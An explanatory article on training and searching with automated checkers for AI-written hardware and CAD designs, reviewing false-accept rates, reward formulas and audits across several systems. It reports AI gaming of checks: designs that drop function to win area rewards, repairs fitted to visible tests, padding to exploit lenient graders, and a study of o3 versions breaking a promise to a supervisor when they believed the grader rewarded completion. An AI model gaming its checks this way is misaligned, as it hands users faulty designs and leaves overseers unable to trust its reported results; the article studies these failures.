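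Mutation scores address a different problem, missing test inputs. Results from *DVBench* and *AutoVeriFix* suggest that this is the more common weakness. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* describes CorrectBench, which runs each generated testbench on several imperfect AI-written designs to judge whether the testbench is sound. This can reveal a testbench that passes every design or one with an odd expected value. But if the AI-written designs all wrap on overflow, a testbench that treats wrapping as correct will look sound even if wrapping is wrong.

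Another approach is to have the model write out its interpretation of the specification before it writes code. In VeriRefine, the model produces a structured description of the circuit and must quote the sentence in the specification that justifies each signal's behaviour, so automatic checks can look for anything missing or unsupported. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, this raised the share of RTLLM designs that were right on the first attempt from 64% to 82%, and it fixed the pulse detector.

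It can't settle a real ambiguity. In another RTLLM task, the specification allows a "valid" signal to rise either with the eighth input bit or one cycle later. The testbench accepts only the later timing, but a quote from the specification could support either one. The brightness example has the same problem. Testing against the written sentence can't determine what 200 + 100 should be, so someone has to ask the customer.

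## How are checkers used as training rewards?

Developers train models on checker verdicts with reinforcement learning. The model writes several designs for the same task, a checker scores each one, and a training program adjusts the model to make designs like the high-scoring ones more likely. No engineer has to read the designs, so training can cover thousands of tasks. But the model learns to produce whatever the checker accepts, including flawed designs that the checker passes by mistake.

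### How a score changes the model

A language model writes a design one token at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. Most of the systems described here compare the designs in a group with each other. Shi and Gao (2025), in *EARL*, give the usual formula for a design's advantage, which determines how strongly training reinforces it:

**advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation**

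When a design has a positive advantage, training raises the probability of its tokens, and a negative advantage lowers it. Training programs also limit how much one step can change a token's probability, so a design error has to score well repeatedly before it dominates the model's designs.

Suppose a checker gives 1 to designs that pass and 0 to those that fail, and the model writes eight designs for a hard task. All eight are wrong, but the checker falsely accepts one. The mean score is 0.125, and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.331. The advantages are:

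**accepted design: (1 − 0.125) / 0.331 ≈ 2.65**

**each rejected design: (0 − 0.125) / 0.331 ≈ −0.38**

In a group with four passes and four failures, each pass would get an advantage of only 1. The formula gives a rare pass the most weight. This helps if the model has found a solution it usually misses, but if the pass is a false accept, training strongly reinforces the mistake.

False accepts make up the largest share of passes on hard tasks. Suppose a checker accepts every correct design and 10% of the wrong ones. If the model gets a task right 90% of the time, about 1% of its passing designs are wrong. If it gets the task right 5% of the time, about 66% of its passing designs are wrong. Training tends to concentrate on hard tasks because a group of designs that all get the same score has no above-average designs to learn from, and several systems discard such groups.

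Identical scores can also hide an error. If the checker wrongly accepts a mistake that spreads to all eight designs, they all score 1 and the task stops affecting the model. The mistake remains because no design scores lower for containing it.

A checker that accepts many wrong designs can still provide a useful training reward if its errors are random. If every wrong design had a 35% chance of being accepted, correct designs would still score higher on average, and training would favour them. But a checker's errors are rarely that random. It may always catch one kind of fault and never catch another. A design whose only fault is one the checker never catches gets the same reward as a correct design, and more training with the same checker won't make the model prefer the correct one.

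### Random tests against a reference

*CodeV-R1* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the simplest reward to train a seven-billion-parameter model to write Verilog. A design earns 1 if it is in the required format and matches a reference design in simulation, and 0 otherwise.

An ordinary program, not a language model, builds the testbench. It uses Yosys to find the reference design's inputs, outputs, clocks and resets, then feeds the same random inputs to the reference and the generated design. A circuit without memory gets 100,000 inputs, which would miss a fault that affects one of 65,536 possible inputs about 22% of the time. A typical circuit with memory runs through 100 sequences of 500 clock cycles with a reset only at the start, and another 100 with random resets. Because each sequence lasts only 500 cycles, these tests would always miss a fault that takes 1,000 cycles to appear.

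The reference designs came from GitHub. One language model described each design in words, and another, DeepSeek-R1, wrote new code from the description. Zhu and colleagues used a task for reinforcement learning only if the new code matched the original. This filter removed many tasks whose descriptions left out something important. Together with filters for difficulty, it reduced about 150,000 examples to about 3,100.

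The researchers measured how often their checker was wrong, which is unusual in this field. They had DeepSeek-V3 insert subtle errors into circuits with memory. The researchers' testbenches caught 65% of these errors, compared with 40% for testbenches that DeepSeek-V3 wrote. The false-accept rate for these errors was therefore 35%, or somewhat less if some of them were harmless. The rate may also have been lower during training, because many of a model's own mistakes are less subtle.

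They also compared each reference design with itself, which should always produce a match, but their testbenches raised a false alarm for 2.7% of the designs. These false alarms probably did little harm to training, because a task whose reference fails against itself would rarely have passed the filter.

Reinforcement learning raised the share of first attempts that passed from 57.4% to 72.9% on RTLLM v1.1, an earlier, smaller version of the RTLLM benchmark. On the specification tasks in VerilogEval v2, the share rose only from 65.2% to 68.8%. RTLLM v1.1 has 29 tasks, so large improvements on a few of them could account for much of the bigger gain.

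### Partial credit

A reward of 0 or 1 gives no guidance when every design in a group fails, so EARL gives partial credit. Code that doesn't compile gets none. Code that compiles gets some credit if its module name and ports partly match the specification, and more if they match fully. A Yosys tool then checks whether the design is equivalent to a reference, and an equivalent design gets the highest score. A design that comes close gets slightly less, though Shi and Gao don't define how close it has to be.

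The advantage formula can make partial credit count for more than intended. Suppose one of eight designs earns 0.3 for having the right ports and the others earn 0. Its advantage is 2.65, the same as if it had worked and earned 1. If another design in the group works and earns 1, the advantage for 0.3 falls to about 0.4. Partial credit therefore has the most influence when no design in the group works. This helps early in training, because the model still has to learn to write valid code, but later it can reinforce faulty circuits that are nearly right. For instance, a reward based on the share of correct outputs would give the faulty ReLU 0.5, because it is right for half of its inputs.

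One remedy is to reduce the easy rewards as the model improves. *ChipSeek* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2025) sets the weight of the syntax reward to roughly one minus the recent success rate, so when 90% of designs compile, the weight falls to about 0.1.

Graded scores, such as geometric overlap for CAD models, are harder to avoid in fields without a simple test of function. The slotted bracket described earlier has 99.3% overlap but would break. If the other seven brackets in its group are solid but slightly the wrong size, with 95% overlap each, the slotted one gets an advantage of 2.65. A circuit board routing score could subtract a point for each DRC violation. Deleting a trace removes its spacing violations, so the score also has to count missing connections, or an empty board would score best.

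EARL's equivalence check should accept fewer incorrect designs than random tests would, but only if the reference design is correct. GPT-4 wrote the training tasks, the reference designs and their testbenches. Shi and Gao kept only examples that compiled, passed their testbench and passed a review by another language model. If a reference design was based on a misreading of its task and still passed all three checks, a generated design with the same error would earn the highest reward. The paper doesn't estimate how often this happens.

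EARL solved 68.9% of the RTLLM v1.1 tasks at least once in five attempts, compared with 54.2% for the best earlier system trained by reinforcement learning. Shi and Gao attribute part of the gain to changing only the 20% of tokens the model was least certain about. The evidence for this is thin, since changing all the tokens solved 18 of the 29 tasks, changing the least certain 20% solved 20, and changing the least certain 80% solved 21.

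### Correctness as a condition

A working circuit can still be too large, too slow or too power-hungry, so some rewards also measure PPA (power, performance and area). Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Alpha-RTL*, use this score:

**score = 0.1 × syntax + 1 × function + 10 × PPA ratio**

The syntax and function scores are 1 for a design that compiles and passes its testbench. The PPA ratio is the product of the reference design's area, delay and power divided by the same product for the new design. A correct design with the same product as the reference scores 11.1, and one with half that product scores 21.1.

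If the program added the three terms for every design, a wrong design with half the reference's product would score 20.1, more than a correct design that equals the reference. The faulty ReLU would score even higher, because its sixteen wires bring the product close to zero, so the ratio has almost no limit. Raising the weight on function from 1 to 10 wouldn't solve this, because a small enough wrong circuit could still outscore a correct one.

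Alpha-RTL avoids the problem by stopping at the first failure. A design that compiles but fails its testbench never reaches synthesis and scores 0.1. A design must therefore be correct to earn any PPA reward, even though the formula looks like a sum. ChipSeek also scores each stage only if the one before it passes, in the order syntax, function, synthesis and PPA. This also saves computing time, because the program doesn't synthesize failed designs.

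The condition is only as reliable as the test used to check it. For ChipSeek, GPT-5 wrote each testbench after seeing both the description and the Verilog code, so an error in the code could carry over into the expected values. The prompt asked for at least ten test cases, compared with 100,000 inputs in CodeV-R1. Chen and colleagues discuss the cost of running the tools and weaker results on control and memory circuits, but do not report how often the testbenches accept incorrect code.

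ChipSeek also calculates a separate advantage for each score and adds them with weights. This keeps a large PPA ratio from outweighing the 0-or-1 scores, but it makes a lone false accept more harmful. If only one of eight designs passes the testbench, only that design has a PPA score above zero. It then gets a PPA advantage of 2.65 in addition to its advantage for passing, even if its circuit is twice as large as the reference.

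The training improved both benchmark measures. For the Qwen2.5-Coder version, the share of RTLLM v2.0 tasks solved within five attempts rose from 68.5% to 84.1%, and the average product of power, delay and area fell from 1.31 times the reference to 0.88 times. When Chen and colleagues trained without the function reward, the share of first attempts that passed fell from 71.4% to 57.1%. Without the PPA reward, that share fell by only 1.4 points, but the product rose from 0.81 to 1.91 times the reference.

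### When a ratio has no limit

A single PPA ratio can let a large gain in one measure hide losses in the others. A circuit with a tenth of the reference's area, twice its delay and three times its power has a product of 0.1 × 2 × 3 = 0.6 times the reference's. Alpha-RTL would give this circuit a score of 17.8, above the 11.1 for matching the reference, but a designer who needs a fast circuit would reject it. Bhadra's GateTruth benchmark caps its PPA score so that a tenfold gain in area can't hide losses elsewhere. A cap also limits the reward a falsely accepted design can get.

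Alpha-RTL has no cap and trains the model on one design at a time. For 100 training steps, the model tries to improve the same circuit, usually starting from its best earlier attempts. On RTLLM v2.0, it produced passing designs for 48 of 49 tasks. On the 44 tasks that every system completed, it cut the product of area, delay and power by an average of 65.1%, compared with 26.1% for the best competing system. The competing systems used a different language model, GPT-4o-mini, and didn't train it, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

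Some of the gains look implausibly large. The 8-bit adder's product of area, delay and power fell to 0.014 times the reference, which would mean cutting each to about a quarter if the reductions were equal. The three competing systems all produced adders 15% worse than the reference. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the timing tool reports zero delay for a few designs, which distorts the product, and that they tested correctness only by simulation.

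Weak tests are another possible cause. The 8-bit adder, the edge detector and the square-wave generator, whose testbenches scored zero in Bhadra's mutation audit, are among the eight circuits with the largest gains in Alpha-RTL. The adder scored about 715, whereas a correct adder with a product 10% below the reference would score about 12. All three circuits may still be correct, but it would be worth checking whether they are equivalent to the reference designs.

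Zhou and colleagues also improved a unit from the open-source XuanTie C910 processor, reducing the product of its area and delay by 59.4%. They compared each attempt with the original unit on about 1,050 tests, including edge cases and inputs chosen to resemble difficult subtractions. This is a more careful check than the weakest RTLLM testbenches, but it covers only a tiny fraction of the roughly 560 trillion possible inputs, since the unit takes two 24-bit numbers and a mode bit.

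### Checking the reward itself

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *SiliconGym*, built a shared environment for this kind of training and used it to find out when rewards go wrong. They took 508 AI-written designs that had passed simulation and had valid PPA measurements. Of these, 54 appeared to be more than 5% smaller than their references, so an area reward would have favoured them. Stricter checks rejected 31 of the 54, or 57%:

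| Result of the stricter checks | Designs |
|---|---|
| A formal tool found different behaviour | 24 |
| The design relied on starting values that the chip may not have | 5 |
| The ports didn't match | 2 |
| No difference found within 20 cycles | 14 |
| Fully proven equivalent | 8 |
| The formal tool ran out of time | 1 |

One of the rejected designs was an audio circuit with 34.9% less area than its reference. The model had replaced 33-bit counters with narrower ones and changed how the circuit counted and reset. The outputs first differed at step 19, so a search of only 15 cycles would have accepted the design. The 57% covers only designs with large apparent savings, so it isn't a general false-accept rate for simulation. A circuit is easy to shrink by leaving out part of its function, so a reward for small circuits tends to favour these mistakes. SiliconGym can require the stricter checks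 before it gives any area reward.

A correct design can also earn a PPA reward for an improvement that disappears when measured with another tool. Zhang and colleagues trained one model with rewards from the open-source tools Yosys and OpenSTA. They found 178 answers that beat their references with those tools, then measured them again with the commercial synthesis tool Genus. Only 34 were still better than the reference, while 98 were practically equal to it and 46 were worse.

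In one case, the model rewrote a comparison so that Yosys produced 10 logic cells instead of 20. Genus produced the same 10-cell circuit from both versions. The model had learned to compensate for a weakness in the configured Yosys flow, and this rewrite is of little use to a company that uses Genus.

ChipSeek's gains over the reference designs held up better in a similar test. Its average product was 0.76 times the reference with Yosys and 0.81 times with the commercial Design Compiler. But its lead over Origen, an earlier model, shrank because Origen's result improved from 1.45 with Yosys to 0.97 with the commercial tool. Both studies suggest that commercial synthesis fixes much inefficient code by itself, so rewards based on open-source tools can overstate the value of rewriting it.

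Even the computer that runs the checker can affect the score. Zhang and colleagues found a 23-line design whose evaluation used up to 16.4 gigabytes of memory. When they ran four identical copies at once, three scored 1 and one scored 0 because the machine ran out of memory. The advantage formula would give the first three 0.58 and the fourth −1.73. SiliconGym gives each evaluation its own fixed memory limit so that other jobs can't change the result.

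### Models that run the checks themselves

In most of these systems, a model submits a design and receives a score. Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RTL-Interact*, train a model to run tools before it submits. The model writes its own testbench, simulates the design, reads the errors and revises the code. When it submits a final design, CodeV-R1's testbench generator compares the design with a reference that the model can't see. For tasks that ask for an improvement to existing code, the design must also achieve that improvement. The reward then depends on how the model got there:

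| What the model did | Reward if the final design passes | Reward if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Passed its own check the first time | 1.5 | 0 |
| Passed its own last check after more than one round | 1.2 | 0 |
| Skipped its own check or didn't pass the last one | 0.8 | 0 |

The bonus again requires a correct design, so a wrong design can earn it only if the final check falsely accepts the design. The final check can miss the same kinds of errors as in CodeV-R1.

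The bonus can also favour a model that tests itself less, among designs that pass the final check, because a weak testbench is easier to pass the first time than a thorough one. After training, the smaller of the two models averaged 1.7 tool calls per task, down from 4.7. Some of the dropped calls were redundant. In one example from before the training, the model reran tests that had already passed. Shi and colleagues don't report whether the remaining tests became better or worse at finding faults.

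Reinforcement learning raised that model's first-attempt pass rate on CVDP, the NVIDIA benchmark, from 39.5% to 44.9%. A plain 0-or-1 reward raised it to only 39.7%, so nearly all of the gain depended on the bonus. A separate test on 100 tasks helps explain this by showing that the model had become better at using a checker's feedback, but not at writing designs without it. Without tools, the trained model solved 26% of the tasks from the description alone, compared with 27% before training. When it received a faulty design and an error report, its success rate rose from 26% to 35%.

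Part of the gain may come from shorter responses rather than better circuits. The share of responses that reached the length limit fell from 33.7% before training to 15.2% afterwards, and a model that runs out of space may never submit a finished design.

### What the gains show

All of these systems improved on benchmarks whose tests resemble their rewards. The higher scores could therefore come from learning to write better circuits or from learning mistakes that both the reward and the benchmark miss.

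Shi and colleagues tested several models under the same conditions, so their results show how far the gains carry over to other tasks. The table shows the share of first attempts that passed when the models worked without tools. Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V3.2 are general-purpose models, and DeepSeek-V3.2 is far larger than the others.

| Model | RTLLM v2 | CVDP, all tasks | CVDP, writing from a specification | CVDP, debugging |
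|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 45.2% | 18.9% | 17.4% | 29.1% |
| CodeV-R1 | 64.4% | 31.7% | 42.3% | 26.9% |
| ChipSeek | 74.0% | 20.4% | 27.7% | 12.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.6% | 36.8% | 38.7% | 45.1% |

On RTLLM, ChipSeek almost matches DeepSeek-V3.2 and leads Qwen3-8B by 29 points, but on CVDP it leads Qwen3-8B by only 1.5 points. CodeV-R1, which was trained to write designs from specifications, does better than DeepSeek-V3.2 at that kind of task on CVDP but much worse at debugging. CodeV-R1's training evidently carries over to new specifications, while ChipSeek's gains look narrower.

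The type of task probably explains much of this pattern, because neither model was trained on debugging. RTLLM's weak testbenches may also explain some of it. The table doesn't show how much each contributed, or how CodeV-R1 and ChipSeek would have scored before their training. Both also started from older models than Qwen3-8B.

A more direct test would apply a stronger checker, such as an equivalence proof, to passing designs from before and after training. If the share of wrong designs among them rose, part of the benchmark gain would be false. Zhang and colleagues ran a related but weaker test in SiliconGym. They trained one model with the open-source simulator Icarus and another with the commercial simulator Xcelium. Changing the simulator used for scoring moved each model's VerilogEval result by less than 0.2 percentage points. The gains therefore don't depend on one simulator, but both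 simulators ran the same tests, so a fault those tests never trigger would pass in either one.

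## What happens when AI optimizes against a checker?

An AI system can optimize against a checker through training, repair or selection. Training changes the model so that it produces more designs of the kind the checker accepts. Repair changes one design in response to the checker's error messages. In selection, the system produces many attempts and keeps one that passes, or the one with the best score, without changing the model or the designs. A mistake learned in training can appear in every later design, while a bad repair affects only one. All three methods favour designs the checker accepts, including those it accepts wrongly.

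### The arithmetic of retries

Suppose 20% of a model's attempts at a chip design are right, and the checker accepts every right design and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, it accepts 20 right designs and 8 wrong ones and rejects the other 72. An engineer who asks for a single attempt usually gets no design, and 8% of the time gets a wrong design that the checker accepted.

If the system retries until something passes, the engineer always gets a design. Of every 28 designs that pass, 8 are wrong, so 29% of the delivered designs are wrong:

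**wrong share = (1 − p) × f / (p + (1 − p) × f)**

Here *p* is the share of attempts that are right and *f* is the false-accept rate. The checker is no worse than before, because 29% of the designs it accepted were already wrong when the system made only one attempt. But a rejection used to end the request, and now it leads to another attempt, which the checker may wrongly accept. With a limit of five attempts, the checker accepts a wrong design for 23% of requests. More attempts bring that figure closer to 29% but never above it. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites work by Stroebl and colleagues on the same limit in software, which more computing cannot overcome.

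The calculation assumes that every task is equally hard. Suppose instead that the model is right 40% of the time on half of the tasks and never right on the other half. On average, 20% of its attempts are still right, and a single attempt still delivers a wrong design 8% of the time. But if the system retries until a design passes, 13% of the designs delivered for the easier tasks are wrong, as are all the designs for the tasks the model never gets right. Overall, 57% of the delivered designs are wrong.

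In this example, the chance that a passing design is wrong also depends heavily on how many attempts it took. It is 29% for a design that passes on the first attempt and 96% for one that passes only on the tenth, because by then nearly all the remaining tasks are ones the model can't do. A report that lists only "passed" doesn't show this difference.

Choosing the best-scoring design that passes the checker is riskier than stopping at the first one that passes. Suppose one in five of the wrong designs that pass leaves out part of the circuit's function, which makes it smaller than any correct design. A system that keeps the smallest passing design will deliver one of these incomplete circuits whenever it has produced one. The chance that it has done so is 15% after ten attempts and 80% after a hundred, and approaches 100% as attempts increase.

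### Repairs that follow the test report

Error messages help an agent fix real faults, but they also show it what the tests cover. Suppose a circuit should limit a 4-bit number to at most 9, and its testbench tries only 3 and 12. The agent's first draft outputs its input unchanged, so the error report shows an output of 12 where 9 was expected. If the agent then changes the circuit to output 9 only for inputs of 12 and above, both tests pass, but 10 and 11 still come out wrong. This can happen without any attempt to cheat, because the agent corrected the only error it had seen.

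Repairs like this raise the false-accept rate. In the earlier example, the checker accepted 10% of the wrong first drafts. Suppose feedback doubles the share of right designs to 40%, but the checker now accepts half of the designs that are still wrong. The formula then gives 0.30 / 0.70, so 43% of the delivered designs are wrong, compared with 29% for blind retries. If the false-accept rate had stayed at 10%, feedback would have cut the figure to 13%. Feedback and blind retries deliver the same share of wrong designs when feedback raises the false-accept rate to about 27%.

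Nobody seems to have measured how often chip designs that pass a checker are wrong before repair and after it. ChipArc, the system whose passing designs Wang and colleagues audited, would be a good place to start. Of its 73 passing designs for large projects, 36 passed on the first draft, 15 on one of the next four, and 22 after repair. The audit found 13 of the 73 wrong, but the paper doesn't report how many of those had gone through repair.

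### HORIZON and the 100% score

*Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* (Yu, Deng and colleagues, June 2026), from NVIDIA, gives the clearest demonstration of what feedback can do. It describes HORIZON, a system in which an agent edits design files, runs a benchmark's tests, reads the results and tries again without human help. The agent repaired designs using GPT-5.3 throughout, and nobody trained the model during the runs.

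After the first iteration, 47.8% of all tasks passed. By the end, HORIZON had reached 100% on every suite, though that figure counts one ChipBench task that still failed as resolved. Yu and colleagues attribute the failure to a mismatch between the task's specification and its test. The table shows some of the suites.

| Tasks | Passed after the first iteration | Iterations needed to reach 100% |
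|---|---|---|
| VerilogEval v2 | 86.2% | 2 |
| RTLLM 2.0 | 78.0% | 2 |
| ChipBench | 20.0% | 5 |
| CVDP, debugging | 25.7% | 13 |
| CVDP, writing checkers for testbenches | 3.8% | 19 |
| CVDP, completing code | 3.2% | 82 |

The first column understates what the model can do in one try, because the agent could leave work for later iterations.

Yu and colleagues warn that the 100% pass rate does not prove the designs are right. The agent could inspect simulator messages, logs and records of each failure, and the tests that guided its repairs also determined whether it had finished. A pass may therefore mean that a design "satisfies the visible harness under the exposed traces" without meeting the specification in general. They did not measure whether, or how much, the designs had been fitted to the tests.

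Other results on the same benchmarks suggest that some of the passes depend on information from the tests. One RTLLM testbench requires a signal that the task's specification never mentions. If HORIZON's copy of the benchmark contained that task, the agent could have passed it only by luck or by learning about the signal from a failed run. Learning from a failed run can be legitimate, since engineers also discover missing requirements this way, but the agent can just as easily learn a quirk of the testbench that isn't a real requirement.

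HORIZON also shows how an agent can stop working once it satisfies the checker. In one category, the agent had to write test inputs for existing designs. When every task had passed, those inputs covered 97.9% of the designs on average, and the system did not try to cover the rest because its only goal was to pass. The uncovered 2.1% did not lower the score, but the tests would have missed a bug there.

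ChipArc hides the testbench code and any reference design from its agents and shows them only a limited part of the test output, so they have less to fit their designs to. At least 7% of its passing designs were still wrong. HORIZON reveals more and allows up to 82 iterations, so without a similar audit, there is no good reason to assume that a smaller share of its passing designs are wrong.

### What engineering studies have documented

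People use "reward hacking" to mean different things. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of rewards for software agents, separates ordinary false accepts, which happen because tests are incomplete or check the wrong thing, from passes that an agent gets illegitimately, such as by using a shortcut left open in its environment. Nearly all the evidence from engineering design concerns ordinary false accepts.

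| Behaviour | What the score rewarded | Evidence in engineering design |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out or changing part of a circuit's function | Small area | Documented: SiliconGym's stricter checks rejected 31 of 54 designs that looked smaller than their references, 24 of them for different behaviour |
| Rewriting code to suit one synthesis tool | Area, delay and power as that tool measures them | Documented: 144 of 178 gains in SiliconGym vanished or reversed with a commercial tool |
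| Passing random tests by luck | One passing run | Documented: ChipArc's stopwatch, which failed with 21 of 40 seeds |
| Fitting a design to the visible tests | A pass on those tests | Feared: HORIZON's developers warn of it but did not measure it |
| Reducing a mechanical part to a trivial solid | A program that runs and produces a solid | Feared: named as a danger, without a published measurement |
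| Exploiting a fault in a simulator | Any result from that simulator | Feared: none of these studies reports a case |

The documented cases show which designs a score favours, but not that models learn to produce more of them. Showing this would require counting such designs before and after training with the score, and no hardware study discussed here reports those counts.

Alpha-RTL, which trains a model on one design at a time, applies the strongest optimization pressure of these systems. Zhou and colleagues made 3,200 attempts at a unit of the XuanTie C910 processor under several conditions. When they only sampled from the untrained model, no attempt was correct. Training the model but starting each attempt from scratch reduced the unit's product of area and delay by 13.3%. Letting the model build on its earlier attempts increased the reduction to 45.3%, and a refined training method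 increased it to 59.4%. Each figure comes from a single run, but the gap suggests that training and repair together search far more effectively than selection alone.

Every attempt was run against the same roughly 1,050 tests, with random inputs drawn from one fixed seed. Zhou and colleagues treat passing these tests as evidence that the new unit is equivalent to the original. After 3,200 attempts, that evidence is weaker than it would be for a design that nobody had tuned against the tests. If only one in a thousand wrong variants could pass, about three in 3,200 would be expected to.

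Another reason to check is that the winning unit's published code reads six internal flags by name from inside smaller blocks, while the ports that should carry those flags are left unconnected. Simulators can follow such names, but support among synthesis tools varies. If the synthesis tool treated the flags as unconnected wires, the measured area would be that of a different circuit from the one that passed the tests. Zhou and colleagues describe simulating the code but not the gates made from it. Comparing the gates with the original unit would show whether this happened, and the unit may well be correct.

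Some large gains survive stricter checks. *ARES* (Cuyckens, Jivanescu and colleagues, 2026) accepts a rewritten circuit only if it passes a long random test and a sequential equivalence check against the original, and it measures every gain with a commercial synthesis tool. On three test designs, ARES cut the product of area, delay and power by 22–28% with Claude Opus 4.6 and by 18–34% with GPT-5.5. Alpha-RTL's average cut on RTLLM was 65.1%. The designs and models differ, so the checks may not explain the whole gap, but ARES shows that an agent can make circuits smaller and faster without breaking them.

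Optimization can also leave a fault unfixed when the score doesn't measure it. In *CktFormalizer* (2026), a system that describes circuits in the proof language Lean, one run optimized for area. The chosen design was smaller but still missed its timing target by 0.37 nanoseconds, the same amount as the starting design.

Poor results can come from weak design ability rather than gaming. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Last Mile of Circuit Design*, asked agents to improve one measure of power, performance or area (PPA) while keeping the others within set limits. The best agent succeeded in only 20% of attempts, and some agents made the protected measures so much worse that their average scores were negative. Since those agents lost points for this damage, they were handling trade-offs badly rather than gaming the score.

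### Simple solids and matching code

The evidence from mechanical design is thinner. *ConCAD* (Zhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to turn pictures of parts into CAD programs. According to the paper, if a model is rewarded for any program that runs, it easily drifts towards trivial shapes such as a cube. The worry makes sense, because a cube is the safest way to produce a valid solid. But the experiments never include a reward based only on whether the program runs, so the claim is a reason for the paper's choice of method, not a finding.

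They did measure a milder version of the problem. One reward gave credit if the program ran and if its text contained the same kinds of features and relations as the original program. After the model was trained on this reward, its parts satisfied slightly more geometric relations (90.8%, up from 90.3%), but their average overlap with the correct shape fell from 0.717 to 0.654.

This result is easy to overinterpret. Another measure of shape error improved slightly in the same test, and rewarding overlap directly also lowered it, to 0.700. Training with these rewards may simply have been unstable. Combining the code and overlap rewards raised the overlap to 0.734, the best result in the study.

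### Circuits that evolved around their tests

Optimization found gaps in hardware tests long before language models existed. In 1996, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a small area of a reconfigurable chip. The algorithm tried many configurations, kept the ones that scored best, and varied them. Circuits scored well if they gave different outputs for 1 kilohertz and 10 kilohertz tones. Thompson provided no clock, which nearly all digital designs use.

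The final circuit told the tones apart by using physical properties of the piece of silicon it evolved on, rather than ordinary digital logic. Nothing in the score discouraged this. Some cells had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson held them at a constant value. It also did worse on a different part of the same chip, and outside the range of temperatures it was exposed to during evolution.

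In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. They gave higher scores to circuits whose output rose and fell at the right rate. Some of the winning circuits worked as radios, amplifying signals from nearby computers instead of generating their own.

Both experiments tested real hardware, so no simulator error could explain the results. A physical test still checks a design under fixed conditions, and the design can come to depend on a particular chip, temperature or room. An AI-designed circuit board that passes on one workbench could have a similar weakness. Ordinary digital design makes Thompson's result much less likely, because clocks, standard cells and timing limits are meant to keep such physical differences from affecting the output.

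### Does training teach a model to exploit the checker?

A model can earn reward for wrong designs because it already makes a mistake that the tests miss. The more worrying possibility is that it finds new ways to pass the tests with wrong designs, so the checker wrongly accepts its designs more often as training goes on.

Zhang tested this in software by training two copies of a small language model on the same 250 Python problems for 400 steps. One copy's reward came from the original tests, about three per problem, and the other's came from a separate set of about 105 per problem. Zhang repeated the comparison with five random seeds.

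The weak tests inflated the training score by 8.37 percentage points. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had passed the weak tests but failed the larger set, and found that about 48% were wrong. The rest failed because of faults in the tests. However, there is no sign that the model learned to exploit the weak tests. The share of false accepts was as high in the first steps as later, and the untrained model already made the same errors. On new problems, the two copies ended only 0.20 points apart, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

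A different kind of checker gave the opposite result. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and Gangadharan, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model had to cite the reasons for decisions about access rights. The setting had only 124,416 possible cases, so a program could work out exactly which reasons mattered. One lenient checker gave high scores to answers padded with extra reasons, and the model learned to add them. That checker's score ended at 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

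*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* found the same trend in medical and scientific answers that a language model graded against a list of criteria. Models increasingly exploited a weak grader as training went on. Stronger graders greatly reduced this exploitation but did not eliminate it.

A likely reason for the difference is that padding works on every question, whereas the gaps in Zhang's tests varied from problem to problem. A habit that raises the score on every problem is easier to discover and reinforce during training. By that reasoning, an area score with weak functional tests is riskier than an ordinary chip testbench, because leaving out logic makes almost any circuit smaller. This is a guess based on work in software and question-answering, and Zhang's models were small and trained only briefly.

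Besides particular tricks, a model may learn a general tendency to adjust its behaviour to what it believes its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls such a model reward-seeking. It is hard to recognise because, as long as the grader rewards good work, it behaves just like a model whose goal is to do the job well.

To separate the two, they trained copies of a model on invented documents with opposite claims about the grader. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one test, the model had to break a promise to its supervisor to complete a coding task. A late version broke it 87% of the time if the documents claimed the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 9% of the time if they claimed it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures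 were 40% and 24%.

Højmark and colleagues expect this tendency to grow with further reinforcement learning, because a model that tracks the grader's preferences scores well in many environments.

The study covers coding and alignment tasks, not chips or mechanical parts. If the finding also holds for engineering design, how carefully a model designs a part could depend on whether it predicts the checker will examine it. For example, it might handle resets properly only where it predicts they will be tested. An audit that the model detects would then overstate how carefully the model usually works.

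### Can a sound checker be gamed?

Some of these problems disappear if the checker is *sound*, meaning that it accepts only correct designs. In the retry formula, *f* is then zero, so the share of wrong deliveries is also zero after any number of attempts. Training, repair and selection can then only lead to correct designs. It matters less for safety whether the checker is also *complete*, meaning that it accepts every correct design. Rejecting some correct designs wastes work but doesn't give anyone a faulty chip.

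ChipArc's work on an encryption accelerator shows how useful strong optimization pressure can be when the checker comes close to this standard. Wang and colleagues ran 1,492 evaluations for about $55 and accepted only versions that passed both simulation and the bounded formal check against the starting design. The mapped area fell by 68% and the energy per operation by 83%. One change replaced a large divider with a small one that works in steps, and another skipped multiplications whose result was already known. The starting design was deliberately simple, so the gains would have been smaller if they had started from an expert's design.

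Engineers can rarely have such a checker for new designs. Of ChipArc's 448 passing designs in the CVDP audit, only 85 (19%) belonged to tasks with an earlier human version that the whole design had to match, and even for those the search covered only 20 cycles. In SiliconGym, the formal tool fully proved just 8 of the 54 designs that appeared smaller than their references. EARL, by Shi, Gao and colleagues, rewards equivalence to a reference design, but a design that narrowly misses equivalence scores only slightly less. Chen and colleagues, like Zhou and colleagues, require only a pass in simulation before a design can earn points for its size or speed.

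Even a full proof shows only that a design meets its specification. In *CktFormalizer*, that specification is written in Lean, and optimization can still sacrifice any requirement it leaves out. A sound check on one question also gives no protection on another. For example, a formal tool may prove that two circuits behave identically while the area score still rewards a rewrite that a commercial synthesis tool would have made anyway.

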